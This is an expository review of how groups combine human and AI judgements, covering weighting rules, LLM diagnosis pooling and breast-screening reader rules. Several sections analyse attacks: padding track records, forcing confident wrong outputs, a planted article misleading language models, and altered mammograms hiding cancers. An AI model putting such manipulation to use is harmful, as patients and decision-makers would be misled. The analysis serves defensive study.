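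A group with a new model may not have enough known answers to fit any weights. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, point out that a scientist can cheaply ask a model to predict a thousand experiments and compare its predictions with their own, but finding out who was right means running the experiments. They therefore study a forecaster who knows everything about the two sets of predictions except how closely the machine's follow the truth. If that were known too, any information in the machine's predictions that the person lacked would reduce the expected squared error. When it is unknown, a positive weight is guaranteed to help only if

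γ < δ × (1 − R²)

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the machine's predictions and the outcomes, γ is the highest plausible covariance between the machine's errors and the person's, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person predicts. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.15 when the person predicts 70% of the variation and below 0.05 when the person predicts 90%. A skilled forecaster can therefore rely on an unproven machine only if the two share very few errors.

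Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with language models' errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found positive correlations. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. The main argument for pairing people with image networks was that their errors had low correlation, and this argument seems to be weaker for language models.

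### Calibrated members can still mislead a group

It is tempting to think that a group needs only calibrated members, since it could then trust whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this is wrong. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which:

- every member reports a calibrated probability of yes;
- a fixed rule turns those probabilities, and nothing else, into a decision;
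- the aim is to be right as often as possible;
- the members' reports may be related in any way.

Here, a rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the group's *least* accurate member, whatever the cases. The theorem states that every reliable rule follows the same member every time, except that it may follow another member who reports a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. The exception holds because a calibrated member who is certain is always right.

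A sensible rule can fail in a group of one person and one machine. Each reports either an 80% or a 40% chance of yes on 100 cases.

| Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Cases | Cases where yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. The person reports 80% on 50 cases, of which 40 are yes, and 40% on the other 50, of which 20 are yes. The same is true of the machine. Each alone would be right on 70 of the 100 cases. If the group averages their probabilities, or follows the more confident member, it answers yes on all 20 cases where they disagree and is wrong every time. The group is right on only 60 cases, fewer than either member alone.

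If the group knew from past cases that disagreement means no, it would be right on 80. Peng and colleagues name two ways around the theorem. One is to learn how the members behave together, as in this example. The other is independence, which Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weights assume but nobody can guarantee for a person and a machine.

The formula must also be able to represent the pattern in the data. Logistic regression with one term per member, fitted to these 100 cases, gives about a 63% chance of yes when the members disagree, the same mistake as averaging. Adding the product x_H·x_M as a term would correct this. Yáñez and colleagues tried such terms and found no improvement, which suggests that their experts' and models' judgements did not interact in this way.

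The theorem does not establish how often bad cases occur, and it applies to counting right and wrong answers. If the group wants its probabilities to have a low squared error, a simple average is never worse than the worst member. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show when a combination can beat the *best* member. In two of their examples, the person has an average loss of 0.75 and the algorithm 0.50, and the person gets 25% of the weight on one kind of case and 75% on the other. Only the spread of the losses differs, so a group cannot tell from average accuracy alone whether combining will beat its best member. When the person's losses on the two kinds are 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the combined loss is 0.53, worse than the algorithm's. When the person's are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.20 and 0.80, the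 combined loss is 0.45, better than either member's.

### People who revise after seeing the machine's answer

The largest review of human–machine decisions appears to contradict the gains from fitted weights. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with a machine did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the machine to begin with, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was better.

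In over 95% of these systems, however, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. The review therefore mostly measures how well people use advice rather than how well a formula combines separate judgements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine are also better at knowing when to trust it. In an experiment they cite, which used the same design for several tasks, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy and the machine with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. Carragher and Hancock's result is consistent with earlier work on face matching. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people with machine advice did not surpass the machine's own accuracy in any of the earlier studies it reviews.

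Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish two possible causes of a poor joint result. The person's and the machine's knowledge may overlap too much for any combination of their judgements to help, or the person may rely on the machine at the wrong times. Steyvers and Kumar propose also collecting separate judgements from the person and the machine, combining these by formula, and comparing the result with the person's final decisions. If the formula does better, the problem is how the person used the machine's advice.

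Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that many experiments gave people no chance to learn when to rely on the machine. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the review told participants the correct answers as they went along. Results in those 10 were somewhat better, at 0.12 above the better member compared with 0.17 below in the rest, but neither figure is clearly different from zero and no experiment varied the feedback directly. The venture tournament is a counterexample to Berger and colleagues' claim that gains are well documented "whenever" a formula combines independent judgements.

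Advice also changes the quantities that the weights depend on. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) considers people who judge alone and then see the machine's answer, and it models the machine as an opinion leader whom they sometimes copy. In the running example of 70% accurate people and an 85% accurate machine, copying half the time raises the share of items on which a person and the machine are both wrong from 4.5% to 9.8%. A group that shows people the machine's answer would therefore have to refit any weights that were fitted to separate judgements.

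### What a machine's weight depends on

Three measurements determine how much weight a machine should get. The weight should rise with the machine's accuracy, vary from item to item only as far as its confidence predicts its errors, and fall the more its errors coincide with people's. Steyvers et al. and Yáñez et al. estimated all three on past items and checked them on held-back items from the same collection. That check guards against fitting to chance patterns, but not against distribution shift, such as the unfamiliar forgeries on which detectors of faked video tend to fail, or against items chosen by an adversary.

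An adversary can make a true record misleading by filling it with easy items. Suppose a machine is right on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. On an even mixture it is right 77.5% of the time, which gives it a log-odds weight of 1.24. If the adversary submits enough easy items to make up 90% of the record, the machine's measured accuracy rises to 91.5% and its weight to 2.38. But its accuracy on the hard items, which the adversary intends to attack, justifies a weight of only 0.41.

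An adversary can attack confidence without changing the record, as with the disguises that could make the face-recognition network confidently wrong. In the earlier example, the person's confidence of 0.9 outweighed the machine's 0.2. If the adversary alters the evidence so that the machine makes the same wrong choice with confidence 1, the sum changes from 0.85 to −1.15 and the group makes the wrong choice too. A machine that has been well calibrated in the past is more dangerous, because the learned β for its confidence is larger. A difference in perplexity, unlike a person's rating, also has no upper limit. Yáñez and colleagues tested a function, with a setting α, that pulls every confidence towards 1, and it made no difference to accuracy with honest members. But the function never returns more than 1 + 1/α, so it would limit how far one extreme report could move the decision.

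Changes in shared errors are the hardest to notice. In the table's 100 cases, the group might have learned to answer no whenever its members disagree. An adversary who influences which cases arrive could then arrange for yes to be correct on all 20 disagreements, on 30 of the 40 cases where both members report 80%, and on 10 of the 40 where both report 40%. Each member would still be perfectly calibrated, be right 70% of the time, and disagree with the other on 20 cases, but the group's accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. The group could not detect this change from separate records of the person and the machine, so it would have to keep checking which of them is right when they disagree.

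## Pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models

The groups described so far chose between fixed options, such as "target" and "no target", but a physician with a new patient has no fixed list to choose from. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled ranked lists of possible diagnoses that physicians and language models had written in free text. They compared the answers using a vocabulary of more than 83,000 disorders.

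The cases come from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on short case descriptions called vignettes. One describes a 40-year-old woman with worsening chest pain, cough, fever, wheezing and a normal chest X-ray, and mentions recent construction in Ohio. Editors check the correct answer before anyone attempts the case. The data cover 2,133 vignettes, 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and lists of up to five diagnoses from each of five language models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B.

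### From free text to a pooled list

The procedure has three steps:

1. Software converts each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" count as the same answer.
2. Each diagnosis scores 1/rank: 1 for first place on a member's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.
3. The software multiplies each score by the member's weight, adds up the scores for each diagnosis and sorts the diagnoses by their totals.

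The software matched 84% of physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models' to a code by their exact wording. For the rest, it picked the code closest in meaning. The second method agreed with the first on 99.4% of the diagnoses that both could handle, but those are the easy ones, so it may be less reliable on the others.

The 1/rank score comes from Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, who pooled lists from physicians and medical students on the same platform. When they counted only the pooled first choice, groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases with 1/rank and 62.3% when every listed diagnosis got equal weight. A steeper score, 1/rank², did about as well as 1/rank.

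Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four fifths, rotating the fifths and repeating the process ten times. Each model has its own weight, but all physicians share one because many of them diagnosed only a few cases. Every weight starts at 1. After each training case, the weight of each member that was right increases by the fraction of the group that was wrong. In a group of three, the increase is 2/3 if only one member is right, 1/3 each if two are right, and zero if all three are right. A wrong answer leaves a member's weight unchanged. Unlike a log-odds weight, this weight depends on who else is in the group.

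Suppose two physicians and a model each list diagnoses, invented here, for the woman with chest pain. The model has a weight of 1.5 and each physician has a weight of 1. Histoplasmosis is a fungal lung infection.

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 1st: 1.00 | 2nd: 0.50 | 2nd: 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Pneumonia | – | – | 1st: 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Asthma | – | 1st: 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
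| Bronchitis | 2nd: 0.50 | – | 3rd: 0.50 | 1.00 |

The group's first choice is histoplasmosis, although only one member ranked it first. The model's first choice, pneumonia, would win only if the model's weight were above 3.

Ranked lists also make it harder for one member to decide the outcome alone. In a yes-or-no vote, a model with a weight above 2 would always outvote two physicians. With ranked lists, its weight would have to exceed 4, because its second choice receives half its weight and both physicians might rank that diagnosis first. An adversary who controls the model can bring the threshold back down to 2 by filling the lower places on its list with diseases that no physician would name.

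### Accuracy of the models and the mixed groups

The study counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis is in first place (top-1), in the first three places (top-3) or in the first five (top-5). The 2024 preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, gives these figures for the models:

| Member or group | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
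| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 51.9% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 39.2% | 44.8% |
| All five models pooled | 48.2% | 65.5% | 71.8% |

Pooling the models raised top-5 accuracy nearly seven percentage points above that of the best model, but did not raise top-1 accuracy. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of cases, less often than every model except Llama 2.

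Adding a physician nevertheless improved every model, and adding more physicians improved it further. The gain was largest for Llama 2 and smallest for Claude 3 Opus. Adding any model to one or more physicians also generally helped on all three measures, even when the model was Llama 2. For top-3 and top-5 accuracy, adding all five models helped at least as much as adding the best single one. For top-1 accuracy, which helped more depended on the number of physicians.

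Zöller and colleagues also compared groups of the same size. Groups were more accurate when the last member added was Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 rather than another physician. Gemini and Mistral also tended to be better additions than a physician, though this depended on the measure and the size of the group. Adding all five models together was also better than adding another physician, but it added five opinions instead of one.

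The learned weights were not the main source of the improvement, since mixed groups with equal weights also generally did better than individual physicians and models. Learned weights usually did better than equal weights, especially for top-1 accuracy. The gains may be smaller in a clinic because the platform's editors favour instructive cases, which may leave out very common and very rare conditions. Zöller and colleagues regard their improvements as an upper bound. Two members of the team have financial interests in the platform.

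### What a physician adds to a model's list

The models omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. Groups of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to these different errors, but the errors are still far from independent. If they were independent, a physician would list the correct diagnosis about 51% of the time whether or not the model had missed it. Some vignettes are evidently hard for both physicians and the model.

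Based on the reported figures, the physician and the strongest model both list the correct diagnosis in roughly 41% of cases, only the model does in 25%, only the physician in 10%, and neither in 24%. No weighting can therefore raise the pair's top-5 accuracy above about 76%. In a pair, a member's weight grows by half a point each time that member alone is right, so the top-5 weights would favour the model by about 2.4 to 1. If the physician's first choice is missing from the model's list, it scores 1, behind the model's first two choices at 2.4 and 1.2. The physician therefore makes the pooled list more complete without changing the top of it.

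### When several models name the same wrong disease

Two members who both get a yes-or-no question wrong have given the same answer. With thousands of possible diagnoses, they may name different diseases. Zöller and colleagues found that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they agreed less often than they did overall. Correct diagnoses therefore collected points from several members, while the points for wrong ones were spread across different diseases. Wrong diagnoses varied less among the models, because two models were more likely to agree on the same wrong first diagnosis than a model and a physician were.

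The learning rule partly corrects for models that duplicate each other. Suppose a group has one physician and two identical copies of a model. When only the copies are right, they gain 1/3 each, and when only the physician is right, the physician gains 2/3. Together, the copies gain no more relative to the physician than a single model would. The correction is weaker with several physicians. The rule also treats all wrong diagnoses alike. Two models that fail on the same cases get the same weights whether they name the same false disease or different ones, although a shared false disease is much more likely to reach the top of the list.

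The study had no adversary, so its data cannot show how a mixed group would perform under attack, but the scoring rule makes some consequences predictable. Suppose someone plants a false medical article that leads all five models to rank the same wrong disease first. With equal weights, that disease gets five points, and two physicians who both have the right answer would lose by five points to two. If the article misled only one model, the physicians would win by two points to one unless other models happened to support the same error. Five models that learned from the same source protect the group little better than one model does, and weights learned before the article appeared would not reflect the change.

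The longer list gives some protection here, but only to a group that looks past the first choice. If the models' other choices are scattered, the two physicians' diagnosis would still rank second, where a doctor who reads the whole list could find it.

Sharing one weight among all physicians creates a different weakness, because a careless or bribed physician counts as much as the best one. Users also report their own level of training. Zöller and colleagues excluded the answers of some users who submitted random characters or profanities, although these users still had access to the platform. A false account that submitted plausible but wrong diagnoses would be harder to notice.

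### Later tests of whether people add accuracy

The five models date from 2023 and early 2024. The physicians added least to the strongest model, so their contribution may well shrink further as models improve. The venture-forecasting tournament also suggests this.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that takes a weighted average of a network's probability and a clinician's confidence, giving the network 70% of the weight with a junior clinician and 50% with a senior one. On scans from an outside source, senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the network. The network alone averaged 97% across several datasets, so it is unclear from these figures whether the clinicians improved on it.

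Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simpler rule on ten existing datasets, four of them medical. A person and a machine judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This is equivalent to an equally weighted vote among the two people and the machine, except that the second person votes only when it could change the result. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people the machine's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was not always more accurate than the machine alone, but where advised people had done worse than the machine, it narrowed the gap.

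The advantage depended on the machine being right, which it was 77% of the time. The table shows the results when the machine's answer contradicted the first person's.

| | Second person, judging separately | First person, after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right: sided with it | 71% | 34% |
| Machine wrong: rejected it | 47% | 80% |

The second person often made the same mistake as the machine, even without seeing its answer. People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which lowered their accuracy when the machine was right and protected it when the machine was wrong. Separate judgement was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the machine was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, advice is more accurate overall when the machine is right less than about 53% of the time. An adversary could reduce a machine's accuracy from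 77% to that level by making it wrong on about 31% of items chosen at random. This estimate assumes that people respond to planted errors as they do to ordinary ones, which Berger and colleagues did not test.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists sometimes dropped correct diagnoses in favour of a language model's wrong suggestions. However, the model helped most with extremely rare diseases, where unaided physicians did worst. None of these studies repeats Zöller and colleagues' comparison using current language models, so it is uncertain how much a physician's separate list of diagnoses would add to the models' lists.

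### Weights that change with the kind of item

A single weight per member works poorly if members are good at different things. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 language models whether news headlines were genuine or had their demographic groups swapped, for example women for men. The study combined the models' answers with those of people from an earlier experiment. Abels and Lenaerts tried equal weights, fixed weights, and separate weights for each member on headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. They tested all learned weights on headlines not used in training.

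| Group of eight | Equal weights | One fixed weight per member | Weights by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Models with the best benchmark scores | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Category weights added almost eight points to groups of people and nothing to groups of randomly chosen models, whose errors were too similar for the weights to help. Abels and Lenaerts measured this similarity with a statistic that is 1 when two members are right and wrong on the same items and 0 when their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.86 among models, 0.39 among people and 0.55 in mixed groups. The diagnosis figures give a value of about 0.6 for a physician and the strongest model.

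The diagnosis study could use medical specialties as its categories, as Zöller and colleagues suggest. But a training set of one fifth of the vignettes has about 427 cases, and the platform distinguishes 145 specialties, so each specialty would have about three training cases on average. Weights based on so few cases would be unreliable and easy to manipulate. Zöller and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus label each case's specialty, which was harmless because the labels did not affect the weights. If the labels did affect them, whoever controlled the labelling model could assign a case to the specialty in which that model's vote counted most.

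## Breast-cancer screening with a machine as one of the readers

Zöller and colleagues learned each member's weight from past cases. Breast-screening programmes instead fix the weights in advance, with a rule for what to do when two readers agree or disagree. They developed these rules for human readers, and several programmes are now testing them with a machine as one of the readers.

In double reading, two specialists examine the same mammogram (a breast X-ray), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. The first reader judges alone, and the second may look up the first reader's opinion. If neither wants a recall, the woman waits for the next screening round. If they disagree, one or more radiologists make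 the final decision, a step called arbitration. Double reading finds 6–15% more cancers, but many programmes are short of the specialists it requires.

### Either, both or arbitration

If each reader has a weight of 1 and a flag is a yes vote, the sum is 2, 0 or −2, and the treatment of a zero determines the rule:

- If a zero leads to recall, one flag is enough. This is the "either" rule.
- If a zero leads to no recall, both readers must flag the case. This is the "both" rule.
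- If a zero goes to arbitration, another person breaks the tie, as in the majority rule that Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested.

Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers flag. At these centres the arbiter decides every flagged case, so a reader's flag only refers the case to the arbiter.

A machine can replace the second reader, with arbitration when it disagrees with the person. It can also act as a third reader, whose flag sends a case to arbitration even if two people saw nothing suspicious. In a more cautious arrangement, the machine's answer counts only when it matches the first reader's. If they disagree, a second person reads the case, as in ordinary double reading. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), Oberije, Currie and colleagues simulated the cautious arrangement on 306,839 past mammograms. This arrangement found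 8.0 cancers per 1,000 cases, compared with 8.1 for two people, and reduced the reading work by about 40%.

### A third reader in a working programme

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested Transpara, a commercial system, on mammograms from 15,356 women in a German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the system's result, and Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. A case went to a meeting if either radiologist flagged it or Transpara scored it 10. At the meeting, two readers and a programme director, who could see the score, decided whether to recall the woman.

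| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The machine increased the number of cancers found by 9.5%. For each extra cancer found, there were about 86 extra case discussions and 15 extra recalls. The machine had no vote at the meeting, so its formal weight in the final decision was zero, but it influenced the outcome by adding cases to the agenda.

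The ten extra cancers may matter less than their number suggests. Nine were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge the concern that screening may find cancers that would never have caused harm. The machine also missed 13 cancers that people found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

As in the face-recognition study, people seem to have shared more errors with each other than with the machine. An average radiologist flagged 76.5% of the 115 cancers and the machine 88.7%. If their misses were independent, two radiologists would both have missed about six of the cancers, and a radiologist and the machine would both have missed about three. The actual numbers were ten and four. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the study had no follow-up to reveal cancers that all three readers missed.

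*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a Scottish study in which people saw the machine's result only when it flagged a case that routine double reading had not recalled. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. A further human review of these cases led to 55 recalls and found 11 more cancers. The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases.

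### How arbitration removes the machine's extra findings

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's system with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that nobody noticed at screening, so the detection rates are low. The machine flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader 43.7%. The machine correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and the first reader 95.2%. At services that arbitrate every recall, replacing the second reader with the machine raised detection before arbitration from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

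Whether women benefit depends on what the arbiters do with the extra flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with the same system on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that their centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The table's pre-arbitration figures for sensitivity (share of cancers flagged) and specificity (share of women without cancer passed) are those of the "either" rule.

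| Readers | Sensitivity before arbitration | Sensitivity after | Specificity before arbitration | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| One person and the machine | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the machine flagged almost ten percentage points more of the cancers than two people did. After arbitration, the difference was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The arbiters overruled the machine on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of them. The machine had marked the wrong place in 36 of these cases, so its flag was of little use to the arbiters. In 24 cases it had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbiters still dismissed the flag.

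Arbitration also created more work. The number of arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every flagged case.

When a simulation has no live arbiters, its assumptions can decide whose opinion prevails when the machine and a human reader disagree. Sharma and colleagues simulated the machine as second reader on 275,900 past cases. If it disagreed with the first reader and the case had not originally gone to arbitration, they used the original second reader's opinion, which in such cases always matched the first reader's. The machine was therefore overruled whenever it disagreed with two people who had agreed with each other, so it could not be credited with detecting a cancer that both had missed.

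Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings, most of them simulations on past data. On average, programmes with a machine found about as many cancers as conventional double reading (a ratio of 1.01) and recalled about as many women (a ratio of 1.00), but recalls varied widely between rules. When the machine's score determined how many people read a mammogram, or whether anyone did, recalls fell by 11% and detection held steady. When the machine replaced a reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise came from a German study that used the "either" rule without arbitration. The share of women recalled there rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, and the number of cancers found did not change. In two other studies, replacing a reader with a machine led to about four times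 as many arbitrations.

### Second readers who see the machine's marks

In most of these studies, people judged the mammogram before they saw the machine's answer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case came with boxes marked by a first reader, which was either a machine or one of five other radiologists. All the boxes had the same style, but in a random half of the cases, the second reader learned whether a person or the machine had made them.

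| First reader | Sensitivity, first reading | Sensitivity, final decision | Specificity, first reading | Specificity, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the machine's false alarms but found few of the cancers it had missed. Knowing who had read first made them more critical. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the machine. But final decisions were less accurate after a machine's reading (80.8%) than after a human's (85.0%), because the machine had made more errors.

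The extra scrutiny led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the machine had marked correctly, but they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked correctly. In six of the 13 cases they did not know that the marks came from a machine, so knowing this cannot be the only cause. They may have recognised the machine's marks because it often marked harmless calcium deposits.

This behaviour is the opposite of automation bias, but it may not carry over to routine screening. More than a third of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in a normal programme, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. The team also included staff of the machine's manufacturer. Even if the scepticism does carry over, it mainly protects against false alarms, because a second reader can only doubt marks the machine has made, and it makes none on a cancer it misses.

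### Altered mammograms

In these studies, no one deliberately caused the machines' mistakes. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested what happens when an attacker alters the mammogram rather than the diagnostic network. They trained a network on images from a hospital in Pittsburgh, then used other software to remove cancerous tissue from images of women with cancer and insert it into images of women without cancer.

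The network had correctly classified 363 of the original test images. After the alteration, it gave the opposite answer on 251 of them, or 69.1%. That figure combines two very different results:

| Alteration | Images the network first classified correctly | Images on which its answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 | 209 (65.5%) |

Hiding a cancer was therefore easier than inventing one, although the first figure comes from only 44 images.

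Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. For images with the cancer removed, the range was 24% to 68%. The most experienced reader, with 14 years in the field, had the lowest score on both measures. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of original and altered images and took the test again with new images. Two of them improved, from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%, but the least experienced reader's score fell from 44% to 27%.

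These results do not support relying on radiologists to filter out altered images. The radiologist who was best at detecting them recognised 71% but also called 6% of the real images fake. If one image in a thousand were altered, this reader would raise about 85 false alarms for each altered image caught. The true ratio could be worse, because in an earlier session, in which every image was real but the radiologists did not know it, the same reader recognised only 60% as real.

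The network was a research model that found only 59.5% of the cancers in the original images, and Zhou and colleagues reduced the resolution of all the images. Current commercial systems may respond differently, and the screening studies described above did not test them on altered images. Later studies have also mostly used research models. *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024) covers models that compare a woman's successive mammograms, which might be expected to detect a sudden change. It reports that an attack on them still worked after adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on manipulated images. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2024), which proposes another defence, describes security studies of breast imaging as scarce.

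### An illustrative attack on each rule

The rule for combining two readers' judgements affects how many cancers they miss and how many healthy women they recall. Suppose that a person and a machine each flag 80% of cancers and correctly pass 95% of women without cancer, and that their errors are independent. The "either" rule recalls a woman if at least one reader flags her, so the pair finds 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, of cancers. The "both" rule recalls her only if both readers flag her, so the pair finds 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The "either" rule also recalls 9.8% of women without cancer, compared with 0.3% under the "both" rule.

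If an attacker hides 69.1% of the cancers that the machine would have found, without affecting the person, the machine's sensitivity falls from 80% to 24.7%. The "either" rule still finds 85% of cancers, but the "both" rule finds only 20%. If the attacker hides 95.5%, as Zhou and colleagues' alterations did, the "either" rule finds 81% and the "both" rule finds 3%. Hiding every cancer from the machine would reduce the "either" rule to the person's own 80% and the "both" rule to zero.

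The result reverses when the attacker wants false alarms. If alterations make the machine flag 65.5% of the healthy women it would have passed, the "either" rule recalls 69% of all healthy women, while the "both" rule recalls 3.4%. The "both" rule can never recall more than the 5% that the person would recall alone.

The table also includes two rules that bring in more people, each assumed to be as accurate as the first person and independent of the others. Under the first rule, an arbiter settles every disagreement between the person and the machine. Under the second, which follows Oberije and colleagues' arrangement, the machine is dropped from the decision when it disagrees with the person, and a second person reads the mammogram. An arbiter then decides only if the two people disagree.

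| Rule | Cancers found, no attack | Cancers found, 69.1% hidden from the machine | Healthy women recalled, no attack | Healthy women recalled, false-alarm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 96% | 85% | 9.8% | 69% |
| Both flag | 64% | 20% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Arbiter settles disagreements | 90% | 72% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Disagreement brings back two human readers | 90% | 81% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

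The two rules with more people are equally accurate without an attack, but removing the machine after a disagreement gives better results under both attacks. A false vote from the machine then leads to extra readings but does not count towards the result. Those readings could still overwhelm a programme, since under the false-alarm attack 66% of healthy women's cases need another person, up from 9.5%. The busy arbiters would probably also become less accurate, which the table does not account for.

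The example assumes that the alteration deceives only the machine, which is optimistic about people, because Zhou and colleagues' software also changed the tissue that radiologists look at. If it hid 69.1% of all cancers from both radiologists and the machine, the "either" rule would find 30% and the "both" rule 20%, and no choice of rule would help much. Radiologists in the study judged only whether images were real, so we don't know how often the alterations would have changed their diagnoses.

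If the alteration deceives mainly the machine, the "either" rule is safer against an attacker who wants to hide cancers, and the "both" rule is safer against one who wants to cause false alarms. A programme that cannot predict the attack also has to consider how soon it would notice one. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system in the background at 12 screening sites in two services, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The cause was distribution shift, because the threshold came from 2016 images and the equipment and readers had since changed. The researchers noticed the excess within about two weeks and adjusted the threshold.

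They would not have noticed hidden cancers as quickly. With eight cancers per 1,000 women, the attack in the example lowers the share of women the machine flags only slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, which could be mistaken for ordinary weekly variation. Many of the missed cancers would be found only when women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening, which in Britain is three years later.

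## Detecting deepfakes with people and detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that machine-learning software has generated or altered to pass as genuine. Deepfakes can therefore serve as deceptive test items without the tampering that Zhou and colleagues had to do with mammograms. A group that must decide whether a recording is real can combine people's votes with the output of a detector, a classifier trained on examples of real and fake material. Because the makers of deepfakes keep changing their methods, a group that weights a detector by its record on older fakes can give it far too much weight on new ones.

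### Images and videos

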